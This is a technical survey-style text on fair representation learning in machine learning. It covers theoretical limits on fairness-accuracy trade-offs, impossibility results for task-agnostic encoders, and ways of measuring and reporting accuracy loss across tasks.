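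In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the limit using only a list of these chances, which they call soft labels, and each person's group. They use one part of the list to estimate the thresholds and the rest to estimate the error and the gap between groups. They adjust λ until the gap matches the permitted level, and repeat this for many levels to get a whole trade-off curve.

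On Adult, the soft labels had to come from a logistic regression trained on the ordinary labels. The estimated curve still lay below the error of every algorithm compared with it, as a true minimum should. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an overconfident regression would also make the curve too low. If it assigns a probability of 95% where the true probability is 80%, the task looks more predictable than it is.

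### Equalized odds permits a perfect classifier

The base-rate gap sets no such minimum for equalized odds, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are.

A minimum appears only if the user also wants similar approval rates. Suppose a classifier approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who would not, and both shares are the same in the two groups. It then approves a group with base rate b at a rate of f + b(t − f). The difference between the groups' approval rates is therefore the base-rate gap multiplied by |t − f|. If the approval rates are close together, t must be close to f, which means that the classifier hardly distinguishes people who would repay from people who would not. From this, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives

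overall error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − demographic parity gap / base-rate gap)

where p is the share of all people with a positive label. In Adult p is 0.243. If the classifier may keep a demographic parity gap of 0.197, the minimum is zero. If the gap has to be 0.10, the minimum is about 12%. If it has to be zero, the minimum is 24.3%, which is the error of the majority baseline, a constant prediction that nobody has a high income. Demographic parity alone allowed an error as low as 6.5%.

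If a representation Z contains no information about the group S, every classifier on Z has exact demographic parity. When base rates differ between groups, such a classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if its true positive rate t equals its false positive rate f, which makes its predictions independent of the label. A bank that needs equalized odds when base rates differ therefore cannot get a useful classifier from such a representation alone. The producer would have to leave some group information in Z, as Madras and colleagues' equalized odds version of LAFTR can, and would need the bank's labels to decide which information to leave.

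### Separating the unavoidable loss from the avoidable loss

When a classifier on Z is less accurate than the unconstrained baseline, part of the loss may come from the fairness requirement and part from an encoder that discards more information than it must. A small example lets us separate the two exactly.

In a simple example, two groups are the same size and a single yes-or-no feature W equals group membership S with probability 0.8. The label Y equals W, so 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have a positive label, a base-rate gap of 0.60. A classifier that uses W makes no errors. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.60. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error is at least 0.30.

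A cautious producer might delete W because it reveals the group. The user then has no information about the label, and since half of all labels are positive, any prediction has an error of 0.50.

An encoder that knows S can do better. It can pass on W with some random changes:

- In group 1, it changes each 1 to 0 with probability 0.375 and leaves every 0 alone. The share of ones falls from 0.80 to 0.50.
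- In group 0, it changes each 0 to 1 with probability 0.375 and leaves every 1 alone. The share of ones rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

Z is now 1 for half of each group, so it carries no information about S. The encoder has changed the value for 30% of people in each group, and a user who predicts Y = Z is wrong about those people, so the error is 0.30, the lowest possible under the theorem. Of the 50 points of accuracy lost by deleting W, 30 were unavoidable under exact parity, and this encoder avoids the other 20.

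The saving depends on letting the encoder use S. Suppose the encoder receives only W, and outputs 1 with probability q₁ when W is 1 and with probability q₀ when W is 0. The share of ones is 0.8q₁ + 0.2q₀ in group 1 and 0.2q₁ + 0.8q₀ in group 0. These shares are equal only if q₁ = q₀, and then the output does not depend on W. Allowing more output values doesn't help, because the same calculation applies to each value. If the producer does not know people's groups, or may not use them, the full 50-point loss is unavoidable in this example. A claim that some loss is unavoidable should therefore specify the permitted gap and whether the encoder has access to S.

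Agarwal and Deshpande proved that, for a single known task, an encoder that uses S and randomness can produce a representation on which the best classifier is as accurate as the best fair classifier on the original data. This holds under demographic parity, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. For demographic parity, one such representation is the best fair classifier's yes-or-no decision, Z. Both groups receive "yes" at the same rate, so Z is independent of S, and a user who copies Z gets the best fair classifier's accuracy.

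Their proof assumes complete knowledge of how records, labels and groups are distributed, but a real producer has only a sample. They also note that randomized decisions can be inconsistent, so an applicant who applies twice might get different answers.

The cost of mistrust measures something slightly different, because it compares the two users on accuracy and fairness combined. McNamara and colleagues showed that it is zero exactly when the trusted user would make the same decision about all the records that the encoder merges into one. They also proved an upper limit that does not require the encoder's maker to have the labels:

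cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ l_S) × average distance between a record and its cleaned version

Here λ is the weight on fairness in the combined measure, and l_Y and l_S limit how quickly the chance of a positive label, and the chance of belonging to a particular group, can change from one record to a similar one. An encoder that changes records only slightly therefore can't have a large cost of mistrust on a task whose labels vary smoothly. But Agarwal and Deshpande point out that a small cost of mistrust doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy compared with the best fair classifier, because in the combined measure a gain in fairness can offset a loss of accuracy.

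The yes-or-no representation avoids all additional loss only because its producer knew which task to preserve. A task-agnostic producer has to choose what to keep without the task's labels.

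## Why does not knowing the task raise the cost?

A bank that wants a fair loan model has to constrain only that classifier, but a credit bureau that doesn't know what its customers will predict has to constrain every classifier that anyone could build on Z, including many that nobody will use. It can only do this by removing information from Z, and an accurate and perfectly fair classifier may need that information.

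### Two coins that together reveal the group

A very small example of this conflict has two equally large groups. Each record has three columns: the group S and two yes-or-no features, X₂ and X₃. Within each group, each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, but the two features always match in group 0 and always differ in group 1.

| X₂ | X₃ | Group S | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
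| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

One team wants to predict the coin X₂ and another wants to predict the coin X₃. Each team could read its answer from the record without error, and its demographic parity gap would be zero because each coin is 1 for half of each group. A method that corrects each team's classifier separately would have nothing to correct. But anyone who has both coins can tell a person's group by checking whether the coins match.

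There are 16 ways to answer yes or no to these four kinds of record. Six of them satisfy demographic parity: always yes, always no, copying either coin, and reversing either coin. The other ten violate it, and the worst of them approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A task-specific method only has to pick one of the six. A task-agnostic encoder has to make the other ten impossible, and it can't do this without making predictions of at least one coin less accurate.

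To see why, suppose Z is independent of S, and let e₂ and e₃ be the error rates of any two classifiers that predict X₂ and X₃ from Z. We can combine their predictions into a guess about the group: group 0 if they match, group 1 if they differ. If both predictions are right, so is the guess, so a wrong guess means that at least one prediction was wrong. But Z carries no information about the group, and the groups are equally large, so any guess is wrong half the time. Therefore

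½ = P(the guess is wrong) ≤ P(at least one prediction is wrong) ≤ e₂ + e₃

The bureau can reach this limit but not beat it. If it passes on X₂ alone, the first team makes no errors and the second can only guess, with an error of 0.50. If it instead picks one of the two coins at random for each person and passes on its value, labelled with which coin it is, each team has an error of 0.25.

Letting the encoder see S doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the bureau made Z. Allowing a small gap doesn't help much. If the best adversary's score is d, any guess about the group is wrong at least (1 − d)/2 of the time, so the two errors sum to at least (1 − d)/2, which is 0.475 when d = 0.05.

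Agarwal and Deshpande define the cost of fair representation as the accuracy of the best fair classifier on X minus the accuracy of the best classifier on Z. They proved that this cost can be zero for a single known task. Here it totals 50 percentage points across two tasks, even though neither task has a base-rate gap, so the bound on single-task error is zero for both.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a similar limit in terms of information. Concept erasure means removing one attribute, such as gender, from a representation without a particular task in mind. If Z contains no information about S, then

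I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | S)

where H(X | S) is the uncertainty about the record that remains for someone who knows the group. Two fair coins can hold two bits of information. For someone who knows the group, though, one coin determines the other, so H(X | S) is one bit, and the bureau can pass on at most half the information in the two coins.

With two groups, this limit is never more than one bit below the total information in X. Real records contain far more than two bits, so the minimum loss is a small share of the total, but that one bit may be all that some team needs. Suppose there are ten coins and a person's group depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. The bureau could pass on nine coins and hide the group completely. By the same argument as before, the error rates for the ten coins must sum to at least 0.50, so their average could be as low as 0.05 even though a team that wanted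 the tenth coin could only guess it.

### How the loss grows with the number of tasks

*Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse* (Maio and Chaintreau, 2020) uses a four-person version of the two-coin example, with two people from each group. To hide the group, the data publisher must give each person the same representation as someone from the other group. However the publisher pairs them, the two people in each pair have the same label on one task and different labels on the other, so one decision per pair must be wrong. The two data users get 6 of their 8 decisions right, although with the original data they could get all 8 right and still satisfy parity.

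Maio and Chaintreau call this extra loss the cost of demographic secrecy. They distinguish it from the cost of fairness, which is what users lose by satisfying parity on the original data. With a single user, both the cost of secrecy and the cost of fair representation can always be zero.

A person's labels on n tasks form a string of n zeros and ones. Two people with the same string can share a representation without causing any mistakes. The publisher therefore matches people from the two groups who have the same string, and must pair anyone left over with someone whose string differs. There are 2ⁿ possible strings, so each new task divides the population into smaller sets. Chance alone then leaves more people without a match, and the accuracy loss grows.

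Maio and Chaintreau analyse this with random labels that are independent of the group and of each other. For N people and n tasks, the expected cost of fairness grows in proportion to n√N, and the expected cost of secrecy grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2)√N. The cost of fairness therefore grows linearly with the number of tasks and the cost of secrecy exponentially, at least while there are many more people than possible strings of labels.

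The loss is nevertheless small in this model because the groups differ only by chance. With about a million people, five tasks, and a fair coin flip for each label, the publisher would have to make about 2,300 pairs with different strings on average. Each of these pairs forces at most five wrong decisions, so at most about 11,400 of the 5.2 million decisions would be wrong, or 0.2%.

When the labels relate to the group more systematically, the loss can be much larger. For two equal groups of any size, Maio and Chaintreau construct tasks on which secrecy reduces the number of correct decisions by at least an eighth, and by at least a quarter if the number of people is a power of two. But these constructions use up to half as many tasks as there are people, far more than a credit bureau is likely to serve.

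### The cost of mistrust

The cost of mistrust, which McNamara and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures what a particular encoder takes away from a particular user. It starts from the user's mistakes about the label:

R_Y = (1 − c) P(Y = 1, Ŷ = 0) + c P(Y = 0, Ŷ = 1)

Here c sets how much a wrongful approval matters compared with a wrongful rejection. At c = ½, R_Y is half the error rate. R_S is the same formula with S in place of Y, so it is high when the decisions would be a bad guess about the group. The combined measure, which the user wants to make as low as possible, is

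R_YS = R_Y − λR_S

Let h* be the best decision rule for a trusted user who has X, and g* the best rule for a user who has only Z = f(X). Then

cost of mistrust = R_YS(g* ∘ f) − R_YS(h*)

where g* ∘ f means applying the encoder first and then g*.

Suppose the encoder in the two-coin example passes on only X₂, with c = ½ and λ between 0 and 1. The cost of mistrust is zero for the team that predicts X₂. It is 0.25 for the team that predicts X₃, because its error rate rises from zero to 50%. The encoder merges records that have the same X₂, and the second team needs to separate some of those records by X₃, while the first team would treat them alike anyway.

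The cost of mistrust can be positive even when the user loses no accuracy. An example from McNamara's thesis has two equally common kinds of record. The first kind has a 30% chance of a positive label and a 60% chance of belonging to group 1. The second has a 50% chance of a positive label and a 40% chance of belonging to group 1. With λ = 1, the trusted user rejects the first kind and approves the second. If the encoder merges the two kinds, the best remaining rule is to reject everyone, and the cost of mistrust is 0.05.

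Yet the error rate is 40% either way, so the entire cost comes from R_S. The trusted user has a better R_S only because they approve 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The merged data are fairer by demographic parity, with a gap of 0 instead of 0.20. A user can score better on the combined measure by favouring one group, so a cost of mistrust is hard to interpret without looking at accuracy and the parity gap separately.

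A producer without labels can't calculate the cost of mistrust, but it can use an upper limit from McNamara and colleagues. The limit is the average distance between a record and its cleaned version, multiplied by a factor for how sharply labels and groups change between similar records. The distance doesn't depend on the labels, so reducing it lowers the limit for every task. McNamara and colleagues also proved that an encoder trained only to reconstruct records and defeat an adversary minimises an upper limit on a combination of the user's errors in predicting labels and the adversary's success. This justifies training without labels if similar records tend to have similar labels.

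This limit is loose in the two-coin example because changing a single coin reverses one of the labels and the group. If the encoder replaces X₃ with zero and keeps X₂, the average distance is 0.5, so the limit is at least 0.5 for both teams. The actual losses in accuracy are 0.25 and zero.

The encoder imposes the cost of mistrust, but it also lowers the limit on every user's demographic parity gap. This limit is 1 − 2B, where B is the best adversary's balanced error rate. Using X₂ alone instead of both coins raises B from 0 to 0.5, which lowers the limit from 1 to 0.

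McNamara and colleagues also trained encoders without labels on Adult and on ProPublica's data on criminal offences in Broward County, Florida. As they increased the weight on fairness, the cost of mistrust rose, but R_Y rose only slightly, especially on Adult. This suggests the unavoidable conflict may be mild in real data. However, they tested only one task per dataset, so they couldn't have found a conflict between tasks.

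### What no representation can guarantee

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) call the search for a representation that guarantees fairness on every task "basically a futile effort". They prove separate results for demographic parity and equalized odds.

The population can change, and no representation that takes more than one value can guarantee demographic parity for every possible population. Such a representation allows a classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer. Any classifier like this must approve some kind of person in one group and reject some kind of person in the other. If half of a new population is of the first kind and half is of the second, the classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so its demographic parity gap is 1.

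For example, a Z that contains only job status hides the group as long as stable jobs are equally common in both groups. But if all the group 0 applicants at a new branch have stable jobs and none of the group 1 applicants do, Z identifies the group perfectly.

Lechner and colleagues give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. But a change in group sizes alone does not break the guarantee, because the gap compares approval rates within each group. It fails when the mix of people within a group changes, as it did with the stable jobs.

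Lechner and colleagues reconcile these results with the many papers that report fair representations by arguing that in most, if not all, of those papers, the designer had access to the population in which fairness was later measured. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), for instance, lets the labels differ between tasks but assumes that the joint distribution of X and S stays the same. Lechner and colleagues consider a fixed distribution unrealistic, because the applicants to a university or a bank vary with the programme, the branch and the year.

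Their proof allows any change, however extreme, but a small change can increase the gap between the groups' approval rates only by a limited amount. If the share of people with any given set of Z values changes by at most 3 percentage points within each group, no classifier's approval rate in either group can change by more than 3 points, so the gap can grow by at most 6. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive similar limits for demographic parity and equalized odds and estimate them on real data. A bureau can also repeat its audit on a new population, which for demographic parity requires knowing people's groups but not their labels.

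Lechner and colleagues proved that if two tasks differ and at least one has a base-rate gap, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks while forcing every classifier to satisfy equalized odds on both. This holds even if the population never changes.

Suppose Z did allow perfect prediction of both repayment and fraud. A user could then use the perfect fraud classifier to decide on loans. Because every classifier on Z must satisfy equalized odds for loans, fraud must be equally common in both groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. The perfect repayment classifier must likewise satisfy equalized odds for fraud, so repayment must be equally common in both groups among fraudsters, and also among everyone else. Together, these conditions fix the proportions of the four combinations of labels, so the proportions must be the same in both groups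 and neither task can have a base-rate gap.

The theorem's statement omits a necessary exception. If one task is the reverse of the other, such as predicting default instead of repayment, Z can be the repayment label, and every classifier on it satisfies equalized odds for both tasks. Equal base rates also don't guarantee success. Neither coin has a base-rate gap, but a classifier that copies X₃ has the largest possible equalized odds gap when the true label is X₂. The proof shows that each of the four label combinations must be equally common in both groups, which is a much stricter condition than equal base rates.

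### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) ask what a producer can promise if it relaxes the extreme demands of perfect accuracy and perfect fairness while the population stays the same. They call Z α-fair if the best adversary's score is at most α, so a small α means that Z hides the group well. They call Z β-discriminative for a task if the best classifier's score on that task, calculated in the same way, is at least 1 − β, so a small β means that Z predicts the label well.

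If α and β are both zero, every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds, even though the producer never saw the labels. When Z determines the label, selecting people by label just selects them by their value of Z. Since Z has the same distribution in both groups, the same is true among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels. Any classifier on Z therefore has the same true and false positive rates in both groups.

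Shen and colleagues proved that this result weakens gradually. They consider seven measures of unfairness, including the demographic parity gap, the differences in false positive and false negative rates, and measures of whether a score means the same thing in both groups. Each is at most

C × max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the group sizes and the base rates.

The guarantee therefore covers only tasks that Z can predict. If the encoder passes on X₂ alone, Z is perfectly fair and perfectly discriminative for the first team but useless for the second. On the second team's task, a classifier that copies X₂ would be very unfair by equalized odds, because among people with X₃ = 1 it approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Shen and colleagues argue that this matters less because nobody is likely to deploy a classifier that can't be accurate. That is reasonable for a user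 who wants accuracy, but it offers no protection against one who wants to discriminate.

When base rates differ, α and β can't both be zero. Shen and colleagues' formula for the trade-off simplifies to

β ≥ q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) × base-rate gap × (base-rate gap − α)

where q is one group's share of the population and p is the share of all people with a positive label. The formula is correct but weak. In the loan example, with equal groups and base rates of 60% and 40%, a perfectly fair Z must have β of at least 0.04, which limits balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative labels) to 98%. Zhao and Gordon's single-task bound already limits it to 90%.

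Shen and colleagues tested the approach with encoders trained on reconstruction and maximum mean discrepancy, without task labels. On Adult, an encoder trained on reconstruction alone let a classifier predict income with 81.1% balanced accuracy and an adversary predict gender with 84.6%. Their fairest encoder lowered the adversary's accuracy to 57.3%, close to chance, but income accuracy also fell, to 68.1%. The fairest of the earlier methods they adapted for unknown tasks hid gender less well (62.8%) and allowed less accurate income prediction (61.0%).

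The guarantees on Adult were valid but often too loose to be useful. For the difference in true positive rates, the guaranteed maximum was 1, which rules out nothing, while the measured difference was about 0.04. Balanced accuracy was only 68.1%, which makes β about 0.64, and at that value the theorem gives only a weak bound.

The same method did much better on MPI3D, a set of object images, with the object's colour as the sensitive attribute. Shape, size and background colour were independent of the object's colour. The adversary's balanced accuracy fell from 93.5% to 50.7%. Accuracy improved for predicting shape and size, and fell from 98.6% to 96.1% for background colour. For background colour, the guaranteed maximum difference in true positive rates was 0.11. The contrast with Adult fits the theory, because a single Z can be both fair and discriminative for a task unrelated to the group.

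### Assuming that users want accuracy

Most of these losses come from guarding against a user who might build any classifier. Lechner and colleagues describe malicious and accuracy-driven users, whom Madras and colleagues called adversarial and indifferent vendors. Lechner and colleagues also add fairness-driven users, who look for a rule that is both fair and accurate.

What the encoder must guarantee depends on the kind of user. If the user is malicious, every classifier on Z has to be fair. If the user is accuracy-driven, only the most accurate classifiers have to be fair. If the user is fairness-driven, Z has to allow at least one classifier that is both accurate and fair. When both coin teams are accuracy-driven, the bureau can give them the raw records. Each team's most accurate classifier copies its own coin and satisfies demographic parity, so the unavoidable total error falls from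 0.50 to zero.

Maio and Chaintreau apply this idea to profit-seeking firms, assuming that each correct decision earns a firm the same amount. They call a representation incentive-compatible if every firm's most profitable classifier satisfies demographic parity. Raw data usually lack this property, but the publisher can often create it by changing a few records.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 520 people in group 0 and 500 in group 1 would repay. The publisher pairs 20 people in group 0 who would repay with 20 in group 1 who would not, choosing pairs whose labels match on every other task. It gives both people in a pair the same record, so the bank has to treat them alike. If the bank approves a pair, group 1 gets one extra approval, and if it rejects the pair, group 0 gets one fewer. Either way, the difference in approvals between the groups shrinks by one, so after 20 pairs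 it is zero. The bank makes 20 mistakes, the fewest possible under parity, and no other firm loses any accuracy.

In the random-label model, Maio and Chaintreau proved that a single representation can usually serve all firms at once without any accuracy loss from keeping the tasks secret. Such a representation exists with probability at least 70% when the population is at least 2²⁰ (about a million) and the number of tasks is a quarter of the base-2 logarithm of the population. They caution that the tasks in this model are independent, and that tasks correlated with each other or with the group would be harder.

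The publisher also has to know every firm's labels, so this representation is no longer task-agnostic. If a firm arrives later with a new task, its most profitable classifier could be unfair. Existing firms could also misstate their aims to obtain the data, or pass the data to someone who wants to discriminate, which is possible because most records still reveal the group. Maio and Chaintreau suggest auditing the firms' decisions, since demographic parity is easy to measure, and discouraging resale with watermarks and regulation.

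Protection that relies on users seeking accuracy is also sensitive to small changes in the data. An extra column can't reduce the unfairness a malicious user can cause, but it can raise or lower the unfairness that results from an accuracy-driven user. Lechner and colleagues constructed an example with 12 people in which the same yes-or-no column raised equalized odds unfairness from 0 to 1/3 when added to one set of columns and lowered it from 1/6 to 0 when added to another. The column on its own had no relation to the group or the label, so a producer couldn't have predicted either effect by inspecting it alone.

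## Which numbers express the lost performance?

Madras and colleagues set out a procedure for getting from an encoder to an accuracy figure, and Gupta and colleagues and Pouget and colleagues later used close variants of it:

1. Train the encoder on whatever the producer has: records, groups and perhaps proxy labels.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that its parameters no longer change, and discard the decoder, the adversary and the proxy-task classifier.
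3. Train an ordinary classifier, with no fairness constraint, to predict a task's labels from Z.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy and the gaps between groups on people who were in neither training set.

Freezing the encoder matters because further training on a new task's labels could make it pass on features it had removed, including those that reveal the group. A real bank couldn't train the encoder further, since it never has X. Leaving out the fairness constraint imitates a user who cares only about accuracy.

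Studies differ in whether they train the classifier on the same people as the encoder. Madras and colleagues tested transfer on the Heritage Health data, which contain the insurance claims and physician records of over 60,000 patients. They trained the encoder on the training set and froze it, then divided about 20,000 other patients into three parts to train, tune and test classifiers for ten tasks. Gupta and colleagues trained the encoder and the classifier on the same people and used new people only for the final test. The two designs can give different losses if an encoder works better on its own training records than on new ones.

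### Four ways to count the loss

In the loan example, accuracy fell from 85% to 83%, a loss of 2 percentage points. The error rate rose from 15% to 17%, a relative increase of 13%.

Madras and colleagues reported the relative change in error. This measure gives a lost accuracy point more weight when errors are rare. For example, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% raises the error by 40%. But the measure can make a total loss look small when the outcome is rare. Suppose 9% of patients file a certain kind of claim, so always predicting "no claim" is wrong 9% of the time. The unconstrained classifier is wrong 8% of the time, and a classifier on Z can do no better than always predicting "no claim". The error rises by only 12.5%, or 1 percentage point, although the user has lost everything the unconstrained classifier had learned.

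A better measure for this case is the share of the learnable margin that survives:

retained margin = (accuracy on Z − majority baseline) / (unconstrained baseline − majority baseline)

The retained margin is 1 if the classifier on Z matches the unconstrained one, 0 if it only matches a constant prediction, and negative if it does worse than that. In the loan example, half the applicants would repay, so the retained margin is 33/35, or 94%. In the claims example, it is 0.

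The baselines that Pouget and colleagues published for census and Heritage Health tasks show how much the same loss can vary in importance:

| Task | Unconstrained baseline | Majority baseline | Margin in points | Share removed by a 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings (census) | 84.2% | 77.9% | 6.3 | 79% |
| Weeks worked (census) | 82.1% | 73.0% | 9.1 | 55% |
| Travel time to work (census) | 72.7% | 59.5% | 13.2 | 38% |
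| Income above $30,000 (census) | 80.1% | 54.7% | 25.4 | 20% |
| Charlson index, a measure of illness (health) | 75.1% | 68.0% | 7.1 | 70% |
| Claims coded MSC2a3 (health) | 78.4% | 61.9% | 16.5 | 30% |

On the earnings task, a 5-point loss leaves a classifier only 1.3 points better than a constant prediction. On MSC2a3, the same loss would still leave it 11.5 points better.

The retained margin is unreliable when the margin is small. If the measured accuracy is off by half a percentage point, the retained margin changes by 8 points on the earnings task but by only 3 on MSC2a3. The retained margin is therefore best reported next to the plain accuracies.

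Z can also be useful when the retained margin is zero. If every patient's chance of filing a claim is below 50%, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, but the classifier may still rank patients well by risk. The AUC measures how well it ranks them when it compares positive cases with negative ones rather than one group with another. Its chance level doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is, which suits a hospital that wants to pick its 100 highest-risk patients.

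*FairPOT* (2025) pairs the AUC with a fairness measure that is also based on ranking. This measure compares the probability that a positive case from one group outranks a negative case from the other with the same probability when the groups are swapped. Because the AUC combines every possible threshold, a bank can't use it to work out how many mistakes it will make at the threshold it has chosen.

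### Tracing a trade-off curve

A 2-point loss in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how fair the predictions became. Researchers therefore train encoders at many fairness weights, repeat the freeze-and-train procedure for each, and plot accuracy against the gap. Gupta and colleagues needed 6,000 passes through the training data to plot 30 points when they trained each encoder from scratch. Starting each encoder from the previous one took 780 passes and worked equally well.

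An invented set of results for the loan task shows how to read such a curve:

| Fairness weight | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 77% |

A weight of 1 gives higher accuracy and a smaller gap than a weight of 5, so researchers call the point for weight 5 dominated and leave it out of the curve. If the regulator allows a gap of 0.10, the best remaining accuracy is 82%, a loss of 3 points. If it allows only 0.05, the best is 77%, a loss of 8 points. Comparing two methods at the same permitted gap prevents one from looking better just because it removed less group information.

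When results are noisy, discarding dominated points also favours points that happened to come out well, and a method with more settings has more chances to produce them. The producer can avoid this by choosing settings on one set of people, reporting results on another, and trying the same number of settings for every method.

The resulting curve shows what a training method achieves and may be far from the best possible curve. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) trained logistic regressions on three samples of census employment data while varying the weight of a fairness penalty. The models fell significantly short of the true Pareto front, which the paper defines as the set of models where no group's loss can be lowered without raising another's.

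### What a single score can hide

Gupta and colleagues summarised each curve by the area of the region it makes achievable, normalised to a maximum of 1. On Adult, their method FCRL scored 0.307, MIFR 0.251, CVIB 0.182 and LAFTR 0.155. These scores rank whole curves but don't give the accuracy at any particular gap. For instance, they don't show that MIFR fell behind FCRL only at larger gaps.

Two very different methods can have the same area. Suppose the plot covers accuracies from the majority baseline of 75% to the unconstrained baseline of 85%, and gaps from 0 to 0.20. Method A reaches 85% when the permitted gap is at least 0.10, and only 75% below that. Method B reaches 80% at every gap. Each covers half of the plot, so both score 0.5. But a bank limited to a gap of 0.05 would get 80% accuracy from B and only the majority baseline from A. The score also depends on where the axes start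 and end, so areas from different papers are rarely comparable.

Averages over tasks can similarly hide a large loss on one task. If a representation loses 1 point on each of nine tasks and its entire 16.5-point margin over the majority baseline on a tenth, MSC2a3, the average loss is only about 2.6 points. Reporting the worst task's loss beside the average would make the large loss visible.

Averaging fairness across tasks can also hide tasks on which it got worse. In the ten-task experiment by Madras and colleagues, one comparison network was trained to be fair only on the original task. Compared with that of a classifier trained directly on the data, its equalized odds gap was 75% smaller on one transfer task (0.026 versus 0.106) and 33% larger on another (0.373 versus 0.280). Madras and colleagues list the gaps for each task but report the change in error only as an average, explaining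 that accuracy varied much less than fairness.

Pouget and colleagues recommend showing a separate trade-off curve for every task, all together. This is much more informative than an average, but it can overstate the performance that all the tasks can reach at once, because the credit bureau can release only one encoder. The best encoder for loans at a gap of 0.05 may have a different fairness weight from the best encoder for fraud. Marking the same encoder on every plot would show what each team gets from it.

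### Variation between runs

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its initial parameters, so each run gives a slightly different classifier. Gupta and colleagues trained each downstream classifier five times and reported the average accuracy and the largest demographic parity gap across those runs, as did Pouget and colleagues. The average indicates the accuracy a user will probably get, and the maximum indicates how unfair a single run can be.

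Suppose the five gaps are 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. The average is 0.05 and the median 0.04, but a bank that trains a single classifier could end up with 0.09. The median, which Madras and colleagues used over seven runs for their curves on Adult, would not show how large that gap is. The maximum would, but it tends to rise with the number of runs, so a worst case from five runs isn't comparable with one from twenty.

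Retraining only the classifier leaves out two other sources of variation. The first is the encoder's training, which is also random and can be unstable when it uses an adversary, so the producer should repeat it too. The second is the sampling of the test set, which all the runs share. With the roughly 11,000 Heritage Health patients in Gupta and colleagues' test set, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points, even if every run gives the same result.

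The kind of classifier also matters, since a producer can't know which one a user will choose. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) trained random forests, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models on cleaned data from a toy example, and compared the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for each.

### Estimating the best attainable curve

None of these measures separates unavoidable loss from avoidable loss, which requires knowing the highest accuracy attainable at each gap. In the invented results above, the classifier lost 3 points at a gap of 0.10. If the best attainable accuracy at that gap were 84%, 1 point would be unavoidable and 2 would be due to the method.

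Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, define two such limits. The data-space trade-off is the best that a classifier can do from the records X. It comes from the encoder f that minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × Dep(f(X), S)

where Dep measures how strongly the representation depends on the group, and λ runs from 0 to almost 1. For equalized odds, Dep compares only people with the same true label. The label-space trade-off uses the same formula, but Z no longer has to come from X. It can be anything computed from the true labels and the groups, as if an oracle had supplied them.

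The two curves divide the plot into three regions. Results below the data-space curve are possible with the available records, results between the curves would require more data, and results above the label-space curve are impossible.

Their method for estimating the curves, U-FaTE, has two parts: a neural network that extracts features from an image or table, and an encoder that turns those features into Z. Training seeks to maximise

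(1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, S)

Dep sums squared covariances between Z and many functions of the other variable, so it can detect curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. With the features held fixed, a standard matrix calculation finds the best encoder exactly, so this step needs no adversary. Training alternates between solving for the encoder and adjusting the feature network slightly. A small classifier then learns to predict Y from the finished Z. The process is repeated for many values of λ. To estimate the label-space curve, the network also receives Y and S as inputs.

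Dehdashtian and colleagues used three datasets. In CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the task was to detect high cheekbones, and the groups were four combinations of sex and age. In FairFace, the task was to predict sex across seven racial groups. In census data from Washington State, the task was to predict employment, with age as the sensitive attribute.

On CelebA and the census data, the label-space curve for equalized odds was almost flat at 100%, because a perfect classifier has no equalized odds gap. The data-space curve was about 20 points lower where large gaps were allowed and about 40 points lower where they had to be small. Most of the fair representation methods tested came close to the best accuracy but couldn't reach the whole range of gaps. An adversarial method called ARL reached the whole range, but its results varied most between runs.

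FairFace had no trade-off to trace, since a classifier could become fairer without losing accuracy. Dehdashtian and colleagues instead compared single points. For the difference in true positive rates, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points | Distance from the data-space estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 93.39% | 1.34 | 0.448 |
| FairHSIC | 91.02% | 1.33 | 0.445 |
| OptNet-ARL | 92.94% | 1.70 | 0.598 |
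| U-FaTE data-space estimate | 96.17% | 0.263 | – |

The distance divides the shortfalls in accuracy and fairness by a maximum value for each, then combines them with equal weights. FairHSIC scores slightly better than ARL on this measure, although ARL was 2.4 points more accurate and had practically the same fairness gap. The published distances are consistent with dividing accuracy differences by 100 and fairness differences by 1.70, the largest fairness gap among the three methods. Under that scaling, one point of unfairness counts about as much as 59 points of accuracy, so the separate accuracy and fairness figures are a better guide than the distance.

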